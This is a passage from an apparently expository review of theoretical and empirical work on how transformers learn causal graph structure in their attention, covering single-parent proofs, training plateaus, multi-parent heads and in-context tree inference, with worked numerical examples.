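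Under these assumptions, Nichani and colleagues show that for some choice of learning rates, stage lengths, and the small constant in the loss, every position that has a parent puts at least 1 − O(1/T) of its attention on that parent after training. With the same settings, the trained model's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at most O(log T / (effective length)^(cγ)), where c is a fixed constant.

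The bound on attention is the important one for reading the graph. For long enough sequences, it guarantees that the parent's weight is above one half, so the readout finds every true arrow. The bound on the loss is much weaker because its exponent in the proof is γ/24, so the guaranteed loss falls extremely slowly as sequences get longer.

The loss bound depends on the second stage, where the position block stays fixed and β₂ grows to the order of the logarithm of the effective length. The growth of β₂ sharpens the last token's attention until it covers only the positions with a matching parent value. In this stage, the symmetry assumption keeps the value block equal to a multiple of the identity plus a constant, and the constant has no effect on the softmax.

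A second theorem covers transition matrices unlike those in training. If every entry of a new matrix is at least γ/S, the trained model predicts its transitions accurately with probability at least 0.99 over the sequence. The model has therefore learned a procedure for estimating matrices and doesn't rely on what typical training matrices look like.

The Dirichlet distribution used in the experiments meets the symmetry and constant-mean conditions. But it can produce entries arbitrarily close to zero, so no single lower bound γ on the transition probabilities works for every matrix. Nichani and colleagues say only that some fixed γ works with probability 0.99 when the Dirichlet parameters aren't too small. The single-parent experiments used a parameter of 0.1, which makes near-zero entries common, and the graph still appeared in the weights. The lower bound therefore seems to matter more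 for the proof than for training. This reasoning doesn't extend to the constant-mean assumption.

### A two-state example

For example, in a chain with two values, a child could copy its parent with probability 0.9 in half the matrices and 0.1 in the other half. The correlation between parent and child would then be +r or −r with equal chance, where r = 0.8.

In two-state chains, a position d steps back scores the correlation to the power d + 1, averaged over the matrices. The correlation is r in half the matrices and −r in the rest, so the parent, one step back, scores r². The position two steps back scores zero because r³ and −r³ cancel. The next-highest score after the parent's is r⁴, three steps back.

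The following numbers are calculated from the published formula, not measured on a trained model. The last column repeats the calculation with the sign fixed at plus, so children always tend to copy their parents.

| Candidate | Mutual information with the child | Score with +r or −r | Score with +r only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position itself | 1 | 0 | 0.80 |
| One step back (parent) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
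| Two steps back | 0.41 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Three steps back | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Four steps back | 0.17 | 0 | 0.33 |

With both signs, this example satisfies the conditions on the matrices for any γ below 0.2, and the parent scores highest by a margin of 0.23. The proof guarantees a margin of only γ³/2S, which is at most 0.002 here, so the worst-case bound is very loose. The scores also don't rank positions by mutual information. The position two steps back is more informative than the one three steps back but scores lower, because its contributions cancel.

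At position 4, for example, the four candidates start with equal weight and the average score is 0.26. The entries for the parent and position 1 grow, and the other two shrink. When the average passes 0.41, the entry for position 1 also begins to shrink.

With the sign fixed at plus, the example breaks only the constant-mean assumption. The average matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal instead of the required 0.5. Each position's score for attending to itself becomes r = 0.80, which is higher than its parent's score of 0.64. Roots also score 0.80 for attending to themselves. Every row of the position block would therefore peak on the diagonal at the end of the first stage, and the readout would produce no arrows.

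The parent is still the most informative of the other positions, and a mask that stopped positions from attending to themselves would put it ahead again, by 0.64 to 0.51. But when tokens tend to repeat, a barely trained model gains most by predicting the last token's value again, which it can do if each position stores its own value. The constant-mean assumption removes this shortcut by making repeats no more likely, on average, than any other transition. The calculation doesn't show whether a model would recover later if both layers kept training. Still, there is no particular reason to expect real data to satisfy the assumption, so it matters more than its place in a list of technical conditions suggests.

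### Which layer learns first

Unlike ordinary training, the proof assumes that the layers are trained separately, with unlimited data, fixed embeddings, and no multilayer perceptrons. In experiments, the graph also appeared when Nichani and colleagues trained all three disentangled matrices at once on batches of 1,024 sequences, and in their standard model with a multilayer perceptron, but the theorem doesn't explain why.

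In the disentangled models, the layers can't have learned in the order the proof uses, because all three matrices started at zero. While the output matrix is zero, attention has no effect on the prediction, so the attention matrices have no gradient and only the output matrix can change on the first step. The theorem begins after this point, with the output block already correct.

Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, show that the order in which layers are trained can decide whether training works. Their model has one attention head and a linear output layer. It has to decide whether a word contains a particular symbol, and must learn from examples which symbol that is. If training starts from uniform attention, takes one gradient step on the attention weights, and then trains only the output layer, it fails for at least one choice of symbol,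 however long the output layer trains. Training succeeds if it takes one step on the output layer, then one on attention, and then trains the output layer until it converges. When both layers were trained together, the output weights singled out the symbol before attention did.

The proof about graphs can still train attention first because the right output block is the identity for every graph. Fixing that block in advance reveals nothing about the graph being learned, and it gives the attention layer a useful gradient from the start. In the symbol task, the right output weights depend on the symbol, so nobody can set them in advance. Han and Ghoshdastidar study a task without positions or a graph, so their result is only indirect evidence here, but it suggests that attention would normally learn late and that the proof trains it first for convenience.

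### The unigram plateau

Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, watched the whole process in trained models. They used two-layer attention-only transformers on the same task, with a chain as the graph and two or three values. They compared the models' predictions with simple strategies as training went on, and found three phases:

1. The models predicted every value with equal probability.
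2. They predicted each value according to its frequency in the sequence so far. This is called a unigram strategy because it looks at single tokens.
3. They switched quickly to the correct bigram strategy, which counts what followed earlier occurrences of the current token.

First-layer attention began uniform. By the end, each token attended to the one before it, and the model had formed a statistical induction head.

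The theorem starts from the unigram phase. With uniform first-layer attention and a tiny β₂, the simplified model predicts the frequencies in the sequence, as these transformers did in the middle of training. The theorem assumes that a model has already reached this plateau and describes how it leaves.

The gradient formula also suggests why the switch is fast. The first layer's gradient is proportional to β₂, so it is small until the second layer develops. Edelman and colleagues likewise report that the first layer's learning signal depends on how close the second layer is to its correct weights. When both layers train together, each improvement in one strengthens the signal to the other. In the proof, β₂ stays fixed during the first stage, which rules out this feedback and makes the stage very long.

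Edelman and colleagues argue that the easy unigram solution, where learning plateaus, may delay the correct one. When they changed the training chains so that token frequencies did not help predict the next token, models converged faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

They also noticed that before the first layer learns the right answer, it develops a bias towards looking back an odd number of tokens, although only the previous token is useful. Their analysis of a simplified linear model predicts this bias, which also appeared in real transformers with relative position embeddings. In the two-state example, positive and negative correlations likewise cancel at even distances but not at odd ones, so the position three steps back gets extra attention and the position two steps back doesn't. Reading the graph from attention too early in training could therefore produce systematic-looking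 arrows that have no counterpart in the data.

Some models never leave the plateau. In *Attention with Markov*, Makkuva, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) trained single-layer transformers on a chain of zeros and ones with one fixed transition matrix. In one case, the chain switched from 0 to 1 with probability 0.5 and from 1 to 0 with probability 0.8. After a 0, the model should have predicted a 1 with probability 0.5, but it ignored the current token and gave a 1 its stationary probability, about 0.38.

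Makkuva and colleagues prove that this is a bad local minimum, a point where small changes to the weights don't reduce the loss although a better solution exists elsewhere. Their proof assumes weight tying, which means that the model uses the same vector to embed a token and to score it at the output. It also assumes that p + q is greater than 1, so that tokens tend to alternate. A likely reason for the bad minimum is that tied weights make it easy to predict a repeat of the current token, because its vector matches itself, whereas alternating data requires predicting a switch. With untied weights, the same model learned the correct probability. Adding layers also solved the problem for this kind of chain. *Local to Global* (2024) keeps the tied weights and studies how the starting values affect which minimum training reaches.

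This failure is narrower than a failure to find a graph. When p + q was less than 1, the tied model predicted correctly even though its attention contributed only about 1% of the attention layer's output. It didn't need attention because the next token's parent is the current token, whose value is already at the position where the model makes its prediction. So a model can learn the dependence while its attention pattern contains nothing about it.

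### Learned embeddings and limited data

The proof uses fixed one-hot embeddings, which keep positions and values separate throughout. By contrast, in *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) analyze a one-layer transformer whose embeddings, attention and output weights are all trained together from small random initial values. Their data comes from a single Markov chain in which one token is much more common than the rest.

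The embeddings and output weights move first and settle into a simple structure that depends only on how common each token is. Attention stays at its small starting values because its gradient vanishes there. The model then reaches a point where it predicts the stationary distribution after every token, much like the plateau above. From there, attention to the most common token grows exponentially. Later the embeddings adjust, this preference fades, and the cycle repeats with a less common token.

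In an experiment with four tokens, one of which made up 75% of the data, every token increased its attention to that common token between steps 350 and 550, and then the other three reduced theirs. Chen and colleagues found similar cycles when they trained the same small architecture on Wikipedia text and on simple children's stories. In one Wikipedia example, the word "continue" attended mainly to whitespace for a time, and mainly to itself by the end.

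Their model has no position embeddings, so it couldn't store a graph over positions. But it does show that, midway through training, attention can concentrate on a token just because the token is common. The graph task's symmetry assumption prevents this by making all values equally common on average across the training set. Ordinary text doesn't satisfy that assumption, so an attention pattern from a partly trained language model could easily reflect token frequency as well as dependence.

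The theorem uses exact averages, so it still doesn't establish how many sequences a model needs. Wu and Cai (2026), in *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure*, answer that question for another type of model. A masked diffusion model starts with every token masked and fills in several at a time. Wu and Cai assume that the data comes approximately from a mixture of hidden Markov trees, in which the visible tokens depend on hidden states that form a tree.

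The number of training sequences needed for a given accuracy provably grows polynomially with the sequence length, the number of token values, the number of hidden states and the number of trees in the mixture, if filling in several tokens at once causes little error. Without such structure, the bounds typically grow with the number of possible sequences, which is 10²⁰ for 10 values and 20 positions. The model doesn't need to be given the trees' structure. The proof also covers learned embeddings and the feed-forward layers that the graph theorem leaves out.

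But Wu and Cai assume that training finds the network with the lowest loss on the training data, and do not show that gradient descent finds that network. Their guarantee is also about the sequences the model generates. A network could meet it without having a tree in its attention patterns, so the guarantee doesn't extend the result about parents to limited data.

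## What happens when a token has several parents?

A transformer can still store the graph in its first layer if it has one attention head per parent, and Nichani and colleagues trained models that did so on three graphs. Their convergence proof doesn't cover these models. The proofs that do cover several parents either use an objective other than next-token prediction or start the heads almost exactly at the solution.

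### One head per parent

When a token has several parents, the transition matrix becomes a table with one row for each combination of parent values. Two parents with three possible values each give 9 rows, and three parents with ten possible values each give 1,000.

In the multi-parent task of Nichani and colleagues, every position has either no parents or exactly k. Root tokens are uniformly random, and each sequence gets a new table. The target's parents can be anywhere in the sequence, whereas in the single-parent task its parent was always the last token.

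One head can't do the copying because if it splits its attention evenly between two parents, it stores the average of their values, and the average of rain and sun is the same whichever parent had which. The construction therefore uses k heads in the first layer. Head 1 copies each position's earliest parent, head 2 copies the next one, and so on. Each head must keep the same role at every position because the second layer compares what head 1 stored at one position with what head 1 stored at another.

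At the last position, the heads instead copy the parents of the target, because the prediction depends on those values. A readout should therefore assign the last row of each position block to the target. The blocks contain no information about the last token's own parents.

The second layer works as it does with one parent, except that each position's score is β₂ times the number of its stored parent values that match those stored at the last position. Only full matches get much weight. Suppose that each token depends on the two before it and the sequence is rain, sun, sun, rain, sun, rain, rain, sun:

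| Position | Own value | Stored by head 1 | Stored by head 2 | Matches with position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rain | rain | rain | 1 |
| 2 | sun | half rain, half sun | half rain, half sun | 1 |
| 3 | sun | rain | sun | 2 |
| 4 | rain | sun | sun | 1 |
| 5 | sun | sun | rain | 0 |
| 6 | rain | rain | sun | 2 |
| 7 | rain | sun | rain | 0 |
| 8 | sun | rain | sun | 2 |

Positions 3, 6 and 8 share the weight, so the model predicts sun with probability two thirds. Counting would give one half, because only positions 3 and 6 had rain and then sun as parents. The last position always matches itself, which adds one false count that matters less as the number of true matches grows.

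To recover the whole graph, one can apply the single-head readout to each position block and pool the arrows.

### What the trained models learned

Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers with k heads in each layer on three graphs. In the first, each token depends on the previous two tokens, and in the second, on the previous three. In the third, the parents of position i are the previous position and the one at (i − 1)/2, rounded down. On all three graphs, each first-layer head learned to attend to one of each token's parents. On the third, for example, one head attended to the previous position and the other to the halfway point.

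The evidence for several parents is more limited than the evidence for single parents. The attention patterns appear as heatmaps, without an average comparable to the single-parent weight of 0.837 on true parents. All three graphs also follow a simple rule, so these experiments don't show how often the heads would separate correctly on random graphs.

The single-parent models started with every weight at zero. This doesn't work with multiple heads, because heads with identical weights receive identical gradients and remain copies of each other throughout training. Nichani and colleagues had to break this symmetry by drawing the initial attention weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01.

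After that, the loss can lead the heads to attend to different parents. Once one head copies the first parent, a second head improves the prediction by copying the other parent, but not by copying the same one. This plausibly explains the heatmaps, but Nichani and colleagues leave the analysis of multi-head training to future work.

### Head collapse

Cheng and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the objective. For a single head, they multiply the mutual information between each pair of positions by the attention weight for that pair and add up the results. In a tree, this sum is largest when each position attends only to its parent.

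When two heads use the same scores, they pick the same parent. Cheng and colleagues call this head collapse. They demonstrated it on a graph with ten positions, where the two heads ended up with identical attention patterns and found only one parent for each position.

Random starting weights wouldn't help here. The objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each head, and all the terms have the same optimum. Unlike next-token prediction, it doesn't reward a head for finding a parent that the other head missed. The collapse in this experiment therefore comes from the objective and isn't evidence that ordinary training would have the same problem.

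### Kernel-guided mutual information

Their remedy is to give each head its own scores. The marginal kernel π_ℓ(s′ | s) is the probability that the child has value s′ if its ℓ-th parent has value s, averaged over the values of the other parents. Head ℓ uses this kernel to score candidates for the ℓ-th parent.

For a pair of values, let r be the probability that s appears at j and s′ at i, divided by the probability the pair would have if i and j were independent. The kernel-guided mutual information for head ℓ is

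score_ℓ(i, j) = sum over s and s′ of P(s at j) × π_ℓ(s′ | s) × f(r) ÷ r,

averaged over all transition tables. Here f is a convex function with f(1) = 0, and different choices of f give different versions of the score. If i and j are independent, r is always 1 and the score is zero. If j really is the ℓ-th parent, the score is meant to equal the ordinary mutual information between parent and child.

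Two versions matter most:

- With f(r) = r log r, the last factor becomes log r. This is the KL version, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.
- With f(r) = r² − r, the last factor becomes r − 1. This is the chi-squared version. If there is only one parent, it is exactly the score g(i, j) that gradient descent computes in the single-parent proof.

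Cheng and colleagues assume that different parents have different marginal kernels. They also assume the estimated scores are accurate to within a quarter of the information gap, which is the smallest difference between a best candidate's score and the runner-up's. They then prove that gradient ascent reaches the optimum in a polynomial number of steps. Each head puts nearly all its attention on the position with the highest score, and roots keep almost uniform attention. All heads can start at zero because the heads' scores already differ.

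Cheng and colleagues prove that the position with the highest score is the right parent, but only for the KL version. That version ranks positions by how closely their joint distribution with the child matches the one the kernel predicts. The chi-squared version doesn't rank positions this way, and a small example shows how it can fail.

Take two values, and let each token depend on the two before it. The child copies its first parent with probability 0.9 if the parents agree and 0.8 if they differ. In the long run, the parents agree two thirds of the time, and the child matches its first parent with probability 0.87 and its second with probability 0.67. These are the scores at position 3, calculated from the published definitions:

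| Score | Head 1, first parent | Head 1, second parent | Head 2, first parent | Head 2, second parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutual information | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.30 | 0.06 |
| Chi-squared version | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| KL version | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Head 2 should attend to the second parent, but it does so only with the KL version. With two equally common values, the chi-squared score is the product of the correlation the kernel predicts and the correlation between i and j. The parent with the stronger correlation then scores highest for both heads, so they again attend to the same parent.

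The KL guarantee has a gap as well. The definition uses one kernel per head for the whole graph and computes it as if every position's parents were neighbors in a chain. The proof assumes that each true parent reproduces this kernel exactly, which holds when each token depends on the ones just before it but can fail in other graphs.

Suppose position 4 has parents 1 and 3, as it does in the graphs that Cheng and colleagues use. With the same copying rule, positions 1 and 3 agree 87% of the time instead of 67%. Head 2's KL scores at position 4 are −0.11 for position 1, 0.05 for position 2, and 0.00 for position 3, so the head would attend to position 2, which has the highest score but isn't a parent. The theorem therefore needs an extra condition on the parents' joint distribution.

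### The experiments and the baselines

Cheng and colleagues tested a single attention layer with two heads on tokens that could each take three values. Their graphs had 5 and 10 positions. The first two positions were roots, and every other position had two parents. They used one fixed transition table, so the model had nothing to learn in context. On the larger graph, the attention patterns matched the true graph for both the KL version with exact scores and the chi-squared version with estimated scores. The chi-squared failure above therefore depends on the transition table.

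Another experiment used a graph in which some positions had only one parent. At two of these positions, both heads attended to the parent. At a third, one head attended to the parent and the other spread its attention over irrelevant positions. Combining the arrows from the heads with concentrated attention still gives the right graph. But when both heads attend to the same position, someone who doesn't know the graph can't tell from this whether that position is the only parent or the heads have collapsed onto one of several.

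The next table compares the KL version with five established methods for learning graphs from data, with results averaged over five datasets of 10,000 samples. Structural Hamming distance is the number of arrows one would have to add, remove or reverse to correct the guessed graph.

| Method | F1 | Structural Hamming distance | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOTEARS (continuous optimization) | 0.210 | 22.2 | 7.279 |
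| PC (independence tests) | 0.267 | 11.6 | 0.096 |
| MMHC (max-min hill-climbing) | 0.581 | 6.0 | 1.830 |
| Hill climbing | 1.000 | 0 | 1.134 |
| A* search | 1.000 | 0 | 1.113 |
| Cheng and colleagues | 1.000 | 0 | 0.057 |

Hill climbing and A* search also recovered every arrow, so the transformer's only advantage over them is speed. Cheng and colleagues adapted NOTEARS, hill climbing and A* search to use the known order of the positions, but mention no such change for PC or MMHC. Without the order, those two must also work out each arrow's direction. NOTEARS was built around linear equations, which poorly fit three unordered values.

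### What the attention layer contributes

We can learn little about ordinary training from these results, because the model never predicts a token. Its attention doesn't depend on token values, and its value matrices pass on only positions, so it produces the same output for every sequence. The data affects training only through the scores, which have to be computed beforehand.

Computing them requires the marginal kernels. For the chi-squared version, Cheng and colleagues estimate these by adding K uniformly random parent tokens to every sequence, followed by a child drawn from the true transition table. The added tokens form a labelled example that identifies the parents and their order, which a model trained on next-token prediction has to infer.

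The objective is also linear in the attention weights, so once the scores are known, the best attention pattern for each head selects the highest score in each row. A short loop over the candidates would return the same graph without a transformer or gradient steps. The theorem shows that softmax attention can carry out this selection, but the scores already identify the parents.

### Parents that are informative only together

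A score for pairs of positions can miss parents completely. Suppose the two parents are independent fair coins, and the child is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the parents differ and 0 if they agree. Four cases are equally likely:

| First parent | Second parent | Child |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The child is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whether the first parent is 0 or 1, so it is independent of the first parent. By symmetry, it is also independent of the second, but the two parents together determine it completely.

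Every pairwise measure of dependence is zero here, including both versions of kernel-guided mutual information. The example also breaks the assumption that the marginal kernels differ, since both give every transition probability one half. With all scores at zero, attention stays uniform, and the readout labels the child as a root. The result is the same if the child is occasionally flipped at random so that every transition has a positive probability.

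The two-layer construction can handle exclusive-or because it counts full combinations of parent values. Learning it by gradient descent is harder, because moving one head from uniform attention towards one parent does not reduce the loss unless another head moves towards the other parent. Training would probably plateau for a long time, but Nichani and colleagues did not test this case.

The random transition tables almost never produce an exact exclusive-or, so each parent usually has some effect of its own. But this effect shrinks as the number of parents grows, because averaging over the other parents' values smooths out the differences between rows. With S values, k parents and independent random rows, all the parents together carry roughly S^(k − 1) times as much chi-squared information as one parent alone. For two parents with ten values each, the factor is about ten.

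### Scoring whole sets of parents

One way around this is to score sets of positions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024) do this in *Unveiling Induction Heads* for n-gram data, where every token's parents are at the same fixed distances back. In their model, each first-layer attention head has a weight for each distance. The feed-forward layer that follows has one trainable weight for every set of heads up to a chosen size. A second attention layer then compares positions using the sets with large weights. For example, if the set for distances 1 and 2 dominates, the model attends to earlier positions whose previous two tokens match the target's.

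The feed-forward layer learns to favor the set with the highest modified chi-squared mutual information. For each combination of values in the set, this measure takes the chi-squared distance between the child's conditional distribution and its overall distribution, multiplies it by the probability of that combination, and averages the results. Multiplying by the probability penalizes large sets, whose exact combinations are rare in a finite sequence. Without this penalty, adding irrelevant positions to the true parents would not lower the measure.

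This measure can detect exclusive-or. In a chain where each token is the exclusive-or of the previous two, flipped with probability 0.2, distances 1 and 2 each score zero alone. Together they score 0.36 × ¼ = 0.09, the highest score of any set.

But if the flip probability is only 0.1, the true pair scores 0.16 and distance 3 alone scores 0.20. Without noise, each token in this chain equals the one three steps back, because two exclusive-or steps cancel. At low noise, that single position predicts the token almost as well as the true parents do and has a smaller penalty. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen set may not be the true parents, but they identify conditions under which it is.

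The paper proves that training converges when the feed-forward layer is trained first, then the first attention layer, and finally the single number that sharpens the second layer's attention. It also reports similar results when everything is trained at once.

The proof avoids the symmetry problem by assigning each head its own distance in advance. Chen and colleagues describe this as breaking the symmetry slightly, but with three heads and three distances, their condition requires each head to start with at least 98.9% of its attention on its assigned distance. This leaves very little for attention to learn, and the feed-forward layer does nearly all the selecting.

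Reading the graph from attention alone can produce false arrows. With three heads and parents at distances 1 and 2, the third head in the illustrated solution still attends three steps back, so pooling the heads would give one false arrow for every two true ones. The feed-forward weights encode which distances are parents, but the readout ignores them. In this model, one could read those weights directly, but an ordinary feed-forward layer doesn't have a separate weight for each set of heads.

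### Stalling on some of the parents

When heads aren't assigned to parents in advance, a transformer tends to learn the parents one at a time. Edelman and colleagues saw this when they trained attention-only transformers with three heads per layer on sequences in which each token depends on the previous two. After the unigram plateau, the models stalled again while predicting from the previous token alone, then suddenly learned to use both.

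*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* explains why training slows down at these points. When a model has learned to use only the most recent k − 1 parents and predicts as well as possible from them, the gradient of the loss shrinks to zero as sequences get longer and the attention weights get sharper.

Roughly speaking, small changes to the weights don't help a model that uses only the previous token. Its predictions are wrong for most combinations of two parents, but they are right on average after each value of the previous token. Because the heads that should carry the older parent are switched off, a small change can only adjust predictions according to the previous token, and the errors this could correct already average to zero.

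The accompanying experiment used five token values, sequences of 32 tokens and two first-layer heads. At first, both heads attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the next plateau, both attended to the previous token. The second head later shifted to the token two steps back, and the model then used both parents.

So head collapse also occurs in ordinary next-token training, but here it was temporary. Someone who read the graph during that plateau would find a clean chain with about half of the true arrows, and would see no sign in the attention patterns that the rest were missing. They could detect the problem from the loss, but only if they knew how low it should go.

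The theorem describes the plateaus but doesn't prove that training will reach them or leave them. It also doesn't determine which parent the model learns first. Under some additional assumptions, a model that uses only the token two steps back is near-stationary too, so a different run could in principle stall after learning only that parent.

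## What happens when the graph changes from one context to the next?

When each prompt has its own graph, a transformer's weights can store only a rule for inferring the graph, and the graph itself appears in the attention pattern on that prompt. *Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) states the general principle that when each sequence has newly drawn parameters, a model can learn from training only what the sequences have in common.

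Nichani and colleagues kept the graph the same throughout training and changed the transition matrix. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structures In-Context*, instead used one transition matrix throughout training and drew a new random tree for each prompt. The trained weights then contained the transition matrix, and the trees appeared only in attention.

Averaging attention over many inputs is useless when the graph changes from one context to the next. In the new task, a position's parent is equally likely to be any earlier position, so an ideal model's average attention pattern is uniform, and the readout would label every position a root.

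### Inferring a tree from examples

Each prompt contains several complete example sequences and one new sequence, all generated from the same tree. Position 1 is the root of the tree, and every other position has exactly one parent. The model has to predict the tokens of the new sequence.

Take the sun-and-rain matrix again, and suppose we want to know whether the parent of position 3 is position 1 or position 2. Three examples are available:

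| Example | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Probability of position 3's value if 1 is the parent | If 2 is the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sun | rain | sun | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | rain | sun | rain | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | rain | sun | sun | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| **Product** | | | | **0.189** | **0.027** |

The two candidates were equally likely beforehand, so position 1 is the parent with probability 0.189 ÷ (0.189 + 0.027) = 0.875. The third example favors position 2, but the other two outweigh it.

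We get the same answer by adding logarithms, which gives −1.67 for position 1 and −3.61 for position 2, and applying the softmax. In general, the probability that j is the parent of h is the softmax, over all candidates j, of

sum over examples of log π(value at h | value at j).

This already has the form of attention, with one score per candidate followed by a softmax.

*Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) defines Bayesian model averaging as predicting a token by averaging the predictions of every hypothesis, each weighted by the hypothesis's probability given the data. If the new sequence starts with rain and then sun, position 3 is sun with probability 0.3 under the first hypothesis and 0.9 under the second. The weighted average gives sun a probability of 0.875 × 0.3 + 0.125 × 0.9 = 0.375.

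An attention weight of 0.875 in this setting indicates confidence that a position is the parent, not how strongly the child depends on it. A head that splits its weight evenly between two positions may be attending to two candidates for a single parent, in which case it would be wrong to count both as parents.

Each position's parent can be inferred separately because the order of the positions rules out cycles. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) addresses the harder problem of running a known causal-discovery solver on the prompt, again with weights fixed before the data arrives. In that problem, the graph must have no cycles, so whether one arrow is allowed depends on the others.

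### How two layers do the calculation

Wei and colleagues give explicit weights for a two-layer attention-only model that computes these probabilities.

Head k in the first layer attends to the same position k examples back. With one head per example, each position in the new sequence collects the values that this position had in all the examples. In the weather prompt, position 1 stores sun, rain, rain; position 2 stores rain, sun, sun; and position 3 stores sun, rain, sun. This attention pattern is the same for every tree, so the graph can no longer be read from the first layer's attention as it could in the fixed-graph task.

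The second layer compares the stored lists using a query-key matrix with one block per example along its diagonal. Each block is the table of log transition probabilities, so comparing the lists at positions 3 and 1 adds up log π for the three pairs, which gives −1.67. The softmax turns the scores into the probabilities of the candidate parents. The scores for position 3 don't use its value in the new sequence, because that is the token to be predicted.

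Wei and colleagues prove that second-layer attention approaches the exact Bayesian probabilities as the first layer's attention gets sharper. But the final prediction differs slightly from Bayesian model averaging because the output matrix also holds log probabilities. The circuit therefore averages logarithms and then applies a softmax, while the Bayesian formula averages probabilities. In the weather example, the circuit gives 0.385 and the Bayesian formula gives 0.375. The difference disappears once attention settles on one parent.

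With enough examples, the model provably selects the correct parent. The proof uses the data processing inequality to show that a child's value is, on average, more probable given its parent's value than given the value at any other candidate position. The proof assumes that transition probabilities and token frequencies stay above some minimum, but not that the tokens follow the stationary distribution.

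Wei and colleagues also examine the gradient at the start of training, for a model whose output is already the stationary distribution. Within each prompt, the gradient is largest for the true parent's score, for the same reason as in the fixed-graph proof. But the true parent may be at position 1 in one prompt and position 2 in the next, so no preference for a position can build up in the weights. The true parents' values relate to their children's values in the same way across prompts, and the second-layer matrix can store that relationship.

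### How close trained models come

Wei and colleagues score a trained model by taking the negative logarithm of its attention weight on each true parent and averaging over positions. A model that put all its weight on the true parents would score 0. With ten examples of ten tokens each and five token values, the trained model reached 0.95 after 1,024 steps, compared with 0.35 for the exact Bayesian calculation. These losses correspond to geometric mean weights of 0.39 and 0.71 on the true parent. The model clearly finds parents in this run, but it is still far from the optimum.

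Part of the gap may come from the first layer, where only seven of the ten heads learned to copy from one particular example each. The second layer then has at most seven examples to compare instead of ten. When Wei and colleagues set the first layer to the constructed weights and trained only the rest, most of the gap closed.

They also checked whether the result depends on their simplified design, which uses relative positions and forces many weights to zero. These tests used shorter sequences of five tokens, where the Bayesian loss is 0.047:

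- A disentangled transformer with absolute positions can implement the same procedure. With hand-built weights its loss was 0.071. Trained versions also found the parents, whether they started from fully random weights or from weights that favored the construction.
- A standard two-layer transformer with learned embeddings, feed-forward layers, and five or ten first-layer heads developed the same two attention patterns. Its loss approached the Bayesian value over 5,000 steps.

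Only three of the five first-layer heads in one model clearly copied from an example, and only four of the ten in the other did. The evidence from the standard transformer consists of attention patterns and losses. It shows that we can read the tree from attention on a prompt, but not that we can read the transition matrix from a standard transformer's weights.

A transformer can predict fairly well without finding the hidden structure in its data. Feder and Urbanke trained transformers on sequences in which each token stands for a pair of independent components, and the assignment of labels to pairs changes with every sequence. They measured the extra loss per token compared with a predictor that has the true parameters. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer models had an extra loss of 0.143 and 0.134 bits in two runs, close to the 0.124 bits of a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs. A Bayesian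 predictor that uses the pairs gets 0.038 bits, and eight-layer models with more training reached 0.040.

### A matrix that looked wrong

If a trained model uses the Bayesian rule, its second-layer blocks should contain log π. Wei and colleagues tested this with 20 token values, sequences of 50 tokens, and three examples, holding the output matrix fixed.

Each row of the transition matrix π belongs to a parent value and sums to one, so applying a softmax to each row of log π gives back π. Applying a softmax to each row of the learned block did not reproduce π. The total absolute difference, divided by the number of token values, was 0.350. This error dropped to 0.028 when the softmax was applied to each column of both log π and the learned block.

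Column normalization is the right comparison because adding a constant to a whole column doesn't change the attention weights. Each column corresponds to one child value. When the model scores candidates for position 3 in a given example, the child's value is the same for every candidate. A constant added to that value's column therefore shifts every candidate's score equally, and the softmax cancels the shift.

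Here is the weather matrix with 2 added to the rain column:

| Parent → child | True probability | log π | Shifted entry | Softmax by row | Softmax by column |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun → sun | 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| sun → rain | 0.1 | −2.30 | −0.30 | 0.45 | 0.125 |
| rain → sun | 0.3 | −1.20 | −1.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| rain → rain | 0.7 | −0.36 | 1.64 | 0.95 | 0.875 |

Someone who normalized the shifted matrix by row would conclude that rain follows sun 45% of the time, even though that matrix produces exactly the same attention as log π. In the one example of the three above where position 3 is rain, the shift raises both candidates' scores by 2, so their probabilities stay at 0.875 and 0.125. The column softmax gives the same numbers with or without the shift.

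Wei and colleagues prove this for any column shift and any number of examples. A row shift can change which candidate wins, because each row belongs to a parent value, which varies between candidates. If the chain is stationary, though, a given value appears equally often at every candidate position in the long run, so row shifts also stop mattering as the number of examples grows.

In the fixed-graph task, shifts along rows were harmless because the position block has its children in rows. Which shifts are harmless depends on which entries are normalized together in the softmax. The output matrix also holds log π, but its softmax normalizes over possible child values for a given parent value, so the row softmax is correct there. Wei and colleagues found that it approximately recovers π.

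We can also recover the transition matrix from the second-layer block after a column shift. The column softmax gives each column up to a multiplier, and we can solve for the multipliers because each row of π sums to one. For the weather matrix, the multipliers x and y must satisfy 0.75x + 0.125y = 1 and 0.25x + 0.875y = 1. This gives x = 1.2 and y = 0.8, which restores the original entries 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. With more values, there is still one equation per unknown, so the solution is normally unique, but solving the equations could amplify small errors in the learned weights.

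The match was worse when the output matrix was trained too. The column error rose to 0.137, but that run also had half as many training steps, so we can't tell which change was responsible.

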